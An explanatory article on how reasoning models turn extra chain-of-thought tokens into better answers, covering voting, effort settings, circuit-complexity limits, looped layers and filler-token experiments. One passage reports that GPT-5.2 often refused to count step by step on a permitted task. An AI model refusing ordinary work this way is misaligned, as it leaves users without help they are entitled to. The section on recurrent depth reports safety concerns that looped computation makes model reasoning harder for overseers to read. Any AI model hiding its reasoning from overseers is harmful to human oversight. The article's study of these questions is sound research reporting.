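# How reasoning models use extra tokens to reach better answers

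## How a language model turns extra tokens into an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives an answer. This text may run to thousands of words, with partial results, changes of plan and checks. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such models have since become a standard part of new releases, as Raschka observes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). Raschka also cautions against taking the word "reasoning" literally, because it describes a kind of output and does not imply any likeness to human thought.

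The gains are large and seem a little odd, because a model receives no new facts while it writes unless it can use outside tools, and its internal settings don't change. Any benefit from the extra text must come from how the model produces text and how its answer depends on what it has already written.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so the model performs the same number of successive steps to produce each token, whether the problem is 2 + 2 or an olympiad problem.

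To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The network then treats the new token as input, just like the words of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer at once gave 27. When it wrote out the steps first, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The 3 was already in the input when the model did the last addition, so the network didn't have to work it out and use it within a single pass. A wrong intermediate result also becomes input to later passes, so writing out steps can also lead to a wrong answer.

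The text between the question and the final answer is the chain of thought, or chain, and its tokens are reasoning tokens.

Language models commonly pick the next token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given question leads to one chain. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs produce different chains. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. Two candidate tokens at 60% and 40% keep those values at T = 1 and move to about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Users of the latest models often can't set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove the setting whenever reasoning is on.

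### The probability of an answer

Call the question x, the chain z and the answer y. The probability that the model writes a particular chain, p(z|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Once the chain is there, the answer has a probability of its own, p(y|x,z). Many different chains can end in the same answer, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

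p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

The probability that the model gives a particular answer is a sum over every chain it could write. Each term is the probability of the chain multiplied by the probability of the answer given that chain. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both build training methods on this formula. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible chains of a thousand tokens. Researchers therefore estimate it by sampling chains and counting how often each answer comes up.

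The formula holds whether z is the complete chain or only its opening. Phan and colleagues use the complete chain. If its last line states the answer, the second factor is either 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes. It is often more instructive to let z be only the opening, such as the lines where the model settles on a method. The second factor then covers everything that may still go right or wrong afterwards.

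A model can also skip the chain and answer directly after the question. The probabilities it then gives are a different quantity from the sum over all the chains it might have written. The direct answer comes from the forward passes immediately after the question, while the sum describes the answers the model gives after writing a chain. Nothing in the network's construction forces the two to agree. Zhou and colleagues note the difference explicitly, and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses a separate symbol for the sum so that readers do not confuse the two.

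In practice the two probabilities can differ widely. Wei and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model solved 17.9% of them when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when eight examples included written steps. These accuracies come from greedy decoding and don't measure the two probabilities directly, but a 39-point gap would be hard to explain if the two were equal.

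Even when a model answers directly, the probability of its answer depends on the instruction. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer first and justify it afterwards. The justification came too late to be input to the answer, but the accuracy of Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, still rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on the AMC 8, an American school mathematics contest. The instruction improved accuracy in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and test. Some of the improvement credited to written reasoning may therefore come from the request for it, so a careful comparison has to keep the wording of the prompt constant.

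*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) states that a chain is useful when p(y|x) is harder to model directly than p(z|x) and p(y|x,z), because the chain then breaks a hard inference into easier ones. This condition does not always hold. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1% when it wrote steps. Small models produced fluent but illogical chains, so the intermediate steps were no easier for them than the answer.

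### Three ways to improve the result

The formula allows three kinds of improvement. Training can make good chains more likely, which changes p(z|x). It can also make the answer more reliable given a full or partial chain, which changes p(y|x,z). The third option is to leave the model unchanged, sample several chains and choose among their answers.

An invented example shows the first two. Suppose a model can take a good or a bad approach to a problem and picks each half the time. The good approach leads to the correct answer 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, so the model's overall chance of answering correctly is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. If training makes the model choose the good approach 80% of the time, that chance rises to 74%, although the model has become no better at carrying out either approach. If the model also learns to check its work, and so switches to the good approach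 in half of the attempts that start with the bad one, the chance rises to 82%.

| Invented example | Takes the good approach | Correct after good approach | Correct after bad approach | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Better choice of approach | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Better choice, plus checking | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |

The split between the last two rows depends on where you cut the chain. Checking is itself text, so if z is the complete chain, a model that checks more often is writing different chains, and the whole gain moves into the first factor. In experiments, "the model picks better chains" and "the model recovers better from bad starts" can therefore describe the same change at different levels of detail.

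The model at the start of the example corresponds to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. In reward training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each final answer, and the training makes correct responses more likely. A reasoning model is usually a base model that has had this training and tends to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

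A reward for the final answer can change the model's choice of approach, even though nobody scores that choice. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for the distribution of chains among correct responses, each chain counts in proportion to its original probability times its chance of ending correctly. In the invented example, the good approach accounts for 50% of all responses but 90% of the correct ones (45 of the 50 in every hundred). Training that favours correct responses therefore favours the good approach too.

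The overall percentages in the example are values of pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. The remaining kind of improvement uses several attempts. In majority voting, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines formally, the model samples N chains of reasoning for the same question, and the most frequent final answer is selected. Phan and colleagues point out that this is an estimate, by sampling, of the answer with the largest p(y|x).

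Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and compared it with greedy decoding. They sampled 40 chains per question from PaLM 540B at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. They explained that correct chains reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty chains tend to reach different ones. A correct answer can therefore win the vote with much less than half of the samples.

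Voting helps less when the faulty chains agree, and it can even lower accuracy. If every failure of the invented model produces the same wrong number and pass@1 is 74%, a vote among three attempts is right 83% of the time. On a harder problem, where the model finds the good approach only one time in five, pass@1 is 26% and voting lowers accuracy to 17%. The gains from voting also level off. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) report that voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but that the improvement stopped before 100 samples. This is expected because voting estimates the model's most probable answer, and once that answer is clear, more samples only confirm it.

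Voting improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 more on some tests than on others. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, with one attempt each, and 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, averaged 12%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the same voting method raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. A better method of choosing among attempts can improve accuracy more than voting does. o1 reached 93% on the AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts at each problem, which suggests that on some problems the correct answer was among the attempts but was not the most common one.

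### From prompts to effort settings

Researchers had language models write out intermediate steps before anyone spoke of reasoning models. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, names as a forerunner the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which were intermediate computations used mostly for tasks about computer programs. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a large model could write such steps without special training if the prompt included a few worked examples, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. The examples soon proved unnecessary too. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also gets a model to write out its steps.

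Chain-of-thought prompting uses the prompt to draw out reasoning steps, whereas OpenAI trained o1 to produce them. It used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chains of thought and reported that accuracy on the AIME kept rising with more training and with more computation when answering. Both results were plotted against computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. OpenAI hid the raw chains and showed users a summary written by the model. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published an account of its reinforcement learning.

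By 2026, users could adjust the length of the chain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, lists five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. No setting turns reasoning off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels with the same names, and its thinking is also always on. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models keep thinking to a minimum at the low level and have no constraint on its length at the highest.

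These settings are looser than a token budget, which is a limit or target for the number of tokens a model may use. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and developers who want a hard limit have to set one separately. In an informal test, the *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 output tokens at low effort and 12,638 at max to answer the same short prompt for a drawing. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra used about 2,300 at both low and medium, then 21,390 at max. The test used only one prompt, with one run per setting, so the exact ratios mean little.

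Accuracy does not rise at a constant rate as a model uses more tokens. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at the high setting, which already provides most of the gain, and warns that max often adds only a little over xhigh. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

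## Composing permutations: what written steps let a transformer compute

For some tasks, the fixed number of layers in a forward pass explains precisely why an answer is easier to produce after a chain of thought than before it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process every position of their input at the same time. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier positions to each position, where a small network processes it. A layer can use only what the layer below has finished, so in a four-layer network a result can go through at most four rounds of this processing before the model has to produce a token. A longer input adds positions that are processed in parallel, but it adds no rounds, as He, Fan and colleagues point out in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

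### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row, ABCDE. The shuffle 2 3 1 4 5 puts the object from place 2 first, the object from place 3 second, and so on, which gives BCADE. The shuffle 1 2 3 5 4 then gives BCAED, and 5 1 2 3 4 gives DBCAE. The task is to find the final row after a long list of such shuffles. Each shuffle is a permutation, and applying one after another is called composing them. Five objects have 120 possible orders.

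The order of the shuffles matters, since applying the same three in reverse order gives ABEDC, so counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough. Adding a list of numbers is much easier for a transformer, because order makes no difference and attention can average over all positions in a single layer.

A model that answers immediately has to compute the final row in one pass through its layers. If each layer handled one shuffle, four layers would handle only four shuffles. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs is faster. In one round, the network merges the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and it then merges the results in the same way. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds still grows slowly as the list gets longer, while the number of layers is fixed.

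A model can write down the row after each shuffle. The next pass then needs only the latest row and the next shuffle, and it can look up the result in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. This step is the same no matter how many shuffles came before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing a result back into the input resets its depth to zero. A row that took all the layers to compute is then available to the first layer of the next pass.

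### Circuits with and without a chain

The mathematical results compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output, so it counts the rounds of work that have to wait for one another. Two classes of problems matter most here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that is at most polynomial in the input length n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A gate may take any number of inputs. The circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
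- NC1 lets the depth grow in proportion to log n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Merging shuffles in pairs fits this pattern, so composing permutations of five objects is in NC1.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on the pair's earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without writing intermediate steps. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length.

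No one knows whether a TC0 circuit can compose permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in 1986 that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into this problem. If TC0 contained it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, and most complexity theorists think they are different. Constant-depth circuits can, however, compose permutations of four or fewer objects.

The separation of TC0 from NC1 is still a conjecture. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a seemingly small strengthening of known lower bounds would prove it, but nobody had published such a strengthening by August 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports on a computer-checked proof that Anthropic released in November 2026. The proof concerns a different separation, for circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication, and doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

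Li and colleagues don't need the conjecture when the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of bits regardless of input length. In that case, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates, and composing permutations of five objects is known to lie outside AC0. The conjecture still matters in practice because, at the input lengths in their experiments, ordinary 16-bit numbers behave more like numbers whose bit count grows logarithmically with input length.

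The limit also covers school mathematics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is some length of expression at which no transformer within those limits can evaluate every expression directly. But a five-layer transformer whose width doesn't depend on the expression's length can write out a correct solution, doing one operation at a time and copying the rest. Modulo 11, for example, (7 + 6) × 3 becomes 2 × 3 and then 6.

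Two general constructions show what a transformer can compute with written steps. In Li and colleagues' construction, the transformer writes out the values of a circuit's gates one at a time. Each pass looks up the gate's inputs, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result. A circuit with a million gates takes about a million tokens, whatever its depth. Merrill and Sabharwal instead simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token per machine step.

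A very short chain adds little. Suppose each token is a 0 or a 1 and the input has 1,024 tokens. A chain of log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, adding at most a constant amount of depth. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

| Written steps for input length n | What a transformer can solve |
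|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only TC0, according to Li and colleagues |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading the input once, including composing permutations |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, according to Merrill and Sabharwal |

The results in the last two rows rest on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that spreads evenly over the positions it selects, positions that don't attend to themselves, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation step in each layer. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, so they reach P/poly, a slightly larger class than P. The limits in the first two rows don't need Merrill and Sabharwal's idealisations. All of these results concern the best possible weights and don't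 establish whether training would find those weights.

### What trained networks learn

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on lists of five-object permutations. They used a million training steps, each with 64 newly generated examples, and varied the number of layers. One group of networks learned to write the running result after each permutation. Another group was trained on the same running results as the correct output at each position, but couldn't write them down and use them as input. The second group controlled for the extra information that a chain gives a network to learn from, which alone might have explained an advantage.

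Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the networks that wrote a chain solved the task well. The researchers measured how often these networks got every token of the chain right when given the preceding tokens, rather than when continuing from their own output. For addition modulo 7, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, even networks with few layers could handle lists of reasonable length without a chain.

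He and colleagues repeated the permutation experiment in 2026 and measured how much a network can compute in a single pass. They used only the 60 permutations that consist of an even number of swaps, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Four-layer networks that wrote the running product reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain of products with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, accuracy fell to chance.

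Networks without a chain computed the running product correctly for about the first 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight, and then failed. These limits stayed the same on longer inputs. These networks, too, were trained on the correct running product at every position, so a lack of examples can't easily explain the failure. The limits are well above one permutation per layer, which suggests that the networks learned to combine permutations in parallel.

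The same experiments show that a network may fail to learn something it could in principle compute. They included another task with 60 possible answers, which combines permutations of four objects with counting modulo 5. A constant-depth circuit can solve this task, but at length 128, networks without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right. They had learned the part of the task that counting can solve and were guessing the rest.

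He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every k-th running product, such as every second or fourth, so that each pass had to multiply k permutations. Accuracy stayed at chance whenever the chain was shorter than the input. The theorems don't explain this when k is small, because networks of the same depth could multiply about 30 permutations in one pass when training gave them the product at every position. More likely, training didn't find the solution without those intermediate products.

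Multiplication also shows why a model's failure without a chain of thought doesn't prove that the task needs one. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes training Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to multiply whole numbers. When it had to answer directly, the model began to struggle with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. When it wrote out intermediate results, it was almost perfect. The paper attributes the difference to the task being serial. But multiplication is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth and sufficient width could do it in one pass. The experiment shows that written steps made the task much easier for this model to learn.

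Large reasoning models compose permutations much less accurately than the theorems show is possible. He and colleagues gave open models from the Qwen3 family the 60-permutation task, described in words as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed the effect of each rotation on every orientation, so each step was a lookup. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. For longer lists, no model exceeded 7.5%. Without a chain, none exceeded 3% at any length. The chain clearly helped, but the much larger general model was usually wrong after eight steps, while a small network trained for the task had no trouble with 128. Errors that build up from step to step may be part of the reason.

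The constructions also do not describe how real reasoning models reason. In Li and colleagues' proof, the chain is only a list of gate values, and the network's position codes encode the circuit's wiring. A real model's chain contains plans, restatements and abandoned attempts, and its useful intermediate results may be only a small part of the text.

### How many tokens a task needs

The theorems about circuits give a rough minimum for the length of a chain. If a problem is outside TC0, a chain with a number of steps proportional to log n cannot solve it. More recent work proves higher minimums for particular tasks, but it uses different simplified models of a transformer.

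*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits the flow of information instead of the depth. Wherever the input is cut into a left and a right part, only a fixed number of individual tokens and a summary of *a* bits can cross from left to right in one pass. The lower bound comes from a counting argument. The summary can take only 2^*a* values, so among more than 2^*a* different left parts, at least two must produce the same summary. The proof constructs these left parts so that attention also picks out the same tokens from both, and then finds a right part for which the two correct answers differ. The model receives the same information in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. To cover chains, the proof keeps this information identical for every token the model writes, which is possible until the chain becomes long enough.

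This gives a minimum proportional to the size of the input for three tasks:

- deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones
- deciding whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another.

For the second task, the researchers also found a method that needs only a number of tokens proportional to the list's length. Other tasks need far fewer. If each entry in a list gives the position of the next one to visit, following these links for k steps takes about k tokens, however long the list is. Tomlinson and colleagues also report that Bavandpour and colleagues proved similar linear minimums in 2025 for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. That proof covers transformers in which each attention head selects exactly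 one position.

The two theories differ on which tasks are hard. A single majority gate can decide whether there are more ones than zeros, so this is about the easiest problem in TC0, but in Tomlinson and colleagues' model it needs a long chain of thought. Their experiments suggest that TC0 overstates what real models can compute without reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on all three tasks fell quickly towards chance as the inputs grew to about 100 items. With reasoning on, its accuracy was almost perfect at every level, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to the length of the input.

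That proportional growth alone doesn't confirm the lower bound, because a model might go through a list item by item even if it didn't have to. Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer with a fixed number of words. On the tasks about sums and paths, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With 200 words, far less text than its hidden reasoning had used, the model was nearly perfect even on the largest inputs. On the task of counting ones, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total, although the steps are easy and it managed the task with hidden reasoning.

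Unless P = NP, a transformer cannot solve the hardest search problems, called NP-hard, even with a chain of polynomial length, because a computer could otherwise solve them quickly by running the transformer.

### Looping the layers

A model can send a result through its network again by writing it down, or by running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call the second method recurrent depth, and a network that uses it a looped transformer. If a group of 20 layers runs three times, a result passes through 60 layers of computation, but the model stores the weights of only 20. Between loops, the result stays a long list of numbers and doesn't have to be reduced to a word.

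Looping can remove the limit only if the number of loops grows with the input. If the number is fixed, the depth is still constant and the model remains within TC0, as He and colleagues note. When the number does grow, looping can take far fewer steps than writing. Merging shuffles in pairs would take about 20 rounds for a million shuffles, whereas writing every row would take a million tokens. Some other tasks don't seem to have such a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that squaring a number n times, and keeping only the remainder after division by a suitable fixed number, takes about n successive steps even with many processors. If so, a looped model would need about as many rounds as a writing model needs steps.

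Looping became news in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that OpenAI had used a new technique to improve the model. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that OpenAI used it for only part of the network and that it can reduce the computing power each prompt needs. Some safety researchers worry that the technique will spread and that people will be able to read less and less of what models work out before acting.

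Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. His statement gives only a ratio, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's number of layers when it released that model in 2023. The statement also leaves open how many times any of Astra's layers run.

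Even if the ratio holds for every token, Astra is still a network of limited depth and needs written steps for long computations. The small networks studied by He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a factor of two might help. Each doubling of the layers, from two to four and from four to eight, let a single pass handle a list nearly four times as long. If something similar holds for a large model, which nobody has shown, Astra could skip some of the steps GPT-4 would have had to write, but a task with thousands of dependent steps would still require a long chain.

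## Dots in place of words: does the content of the chain matter?

A written step adds an intermediate result to the input and gives the network one more position at which to compute. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the chain with filler, such as a row of dots, which adds positions but carries no results. If accuracy still rises, the words can't be the whole explanation.

### Adding digits at every dot

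In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle that suits this test. Given a list of short digit strings, the network has to decide whether any three add up to zero when it adds each digit place separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first place and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both count as 0. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples.

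The network had four layers and 34 million parameters. Half of its ten million training examples contained a chain that worked through the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of 12 strings, the network reached 100% accuracy with dots. A network that had to answer immediately reached 66%, although it made five times as many passes through its training data. On lists of six, a network could learn the puzzle with or without dots.

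Dots help here because the task divides into independent pieces. At each dot, one layer can fetch two strings and add them, and the next layer can look for a third string that brings the sum to zero. The final position only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. To test whether a trained network used the dots for this kind of computation, the researchers froze it and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer could use 60% of them.

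Dots can't lengthen a sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before. The third layer at one dot can use what the second layer computed at earlier dots, but no result gets back to the first layer, because the next input is a dot whatever the network has computed. A written token would carry the result back. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many dots is still limited to TC0, though dots probably let it solve more of the problems in that class. This fits He and colleagues' finding that filler could not replace the written products when networks composed permutations.

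It was also hard to train networks to use dots. Networks trained only on dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than networks without dots. Others were trained on a mixture of dots and chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human explanations. In eight of nine runs, the dots didn't help these networks either. Ordinary language models learn mostly from explanations of this kind, so there was little reason to expect them to use filler.

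Early tests found no benefit from filler tokens for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 (Sachan, 2023, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*). Other researchers trained models to use empty tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Goyal and colleagues improved a model's results on a range of tests by putting special "pause" tokens into its initial training. Adding the pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results.

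### Filler in models of 2025 and 2026

Some later models do better with filler, although nobody is known to have trained them to use it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 mostly easy math competition problems and had them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems, and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were inserted between the problem and the answer. Dots, lorem ipsum, and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as the numbers.

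The prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, so a reader asked whether this description caused the gain. Greenblatt then announced filler without supplying any, and accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as the baseline without filler. With the filler present but described as "distractor tokens", accuracy was 51.1%. For this model, at least, the extra positions produced the gain.

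Filler does not help every model. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from it. Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points on the competition problems, but its accuracy on generated arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the scoring, because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off and Greenblatt counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions that link several facts. To answer one of them, a model must recall Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37), the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska), and that state's flower (goldenrod). Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions with two steps and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Filler can evidently help with a short series of dependent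 steps, perhaps by making each lookup more reliable, but it didn't greatly increase the number of steps models could handle.

Brauer and colleagues examined two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what happens at the dots. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but only if it came after the question. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which token each layer's result is closest to. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing.

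A number that can be read at the dots might still not affect the answer, so the researchers also moved the internal results stored there from one problem to a second. The two problems required different facts but added the same number to them. After the move, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model still had access to the second problem's question, which may explain why its answer didn't switch more often.

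These two models had no reward training for long chains. Kimi K2.5 had such training, and filler also raised its score on the systems of equations from 31% to 46% when its normal reasoning was suppressed. It could write the filler itself when the prompt included examples.

### How much of the gain filler recovers

Reasoning improves answers even to questions about a single fact, which seem to need no intermediate steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took chains that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for factual questions, replaced each with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer after this filler. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off but gave the correct year, 2018, after the filler.

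Switching to reasoning mode could by itself have changed the answers, so the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. The longer filler did consistently better. But on SimpleQA Verified, one of their two question sets, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The table compares filler with written reasoning in the experiments that measured both. Its second row comes from another of Pfau and colleagues' puzzles, in which the network counts the pairs in a list that add up to zero. The list is encoded, and only its last token identifies the code, so the network can't start the sums until it reaches that token.

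| Test and model | Answer at once | After filler | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples that sum to zero, lists of 12, small transformer (Pfau and colleagues) | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs that sum to zero, coded lists, small transformer (Pfau and colleagues) | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gekhman and colleagues) | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Gekhman and colleagues) | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
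| Easy competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 (Greenblatt) | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% |

For the two puzzles and the factual questions, filler provided most of the gain. (The last figures for Gemini leave out a few of the 1,000 questions in each set, so that comparison is approximate.) On competition mathematics, filler provided only about an eighth of the gain. A competition problem usually requires results that depend on earlier results, and dots cannot record those for later steps.

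The words in the chain matter even for factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's chains and removed every statement that gave away the answer. The model did better with this list in its input than with filler of the same length, even with reasoning switched off. For example, having the first nine kings of Nepal in the input helped it name the tenth. False facts lowered accuracy; on EntityQuestions, 71.1% of chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, against 32.2% of chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions explain part of that gap, because they make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but chains with false facts also did worse than other chains for the same question.

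The number of tokens is also a poor guide to the benefit in another experiment. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. A player can fail by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results, and the researchers measured how much each kind of failure lowered the success rate.

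Across eight models, more reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Yet gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used more tokens in the pressing rounds (about 8,000 to 12,000) than for the final decision (2,000 to 5,000). This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with the lists of facts, because the two phases are different tasks with different room for improvement, and the token counts come from only one model. It still counts against any rule that ties accuracy to length regardless of the task.

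### Chains that belong to another problem

Training can also go beyond filler, teaching a network to write chains that are wrong for the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The chains came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell it considered, with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. Because the steps follow exact rules, a program could check each one.

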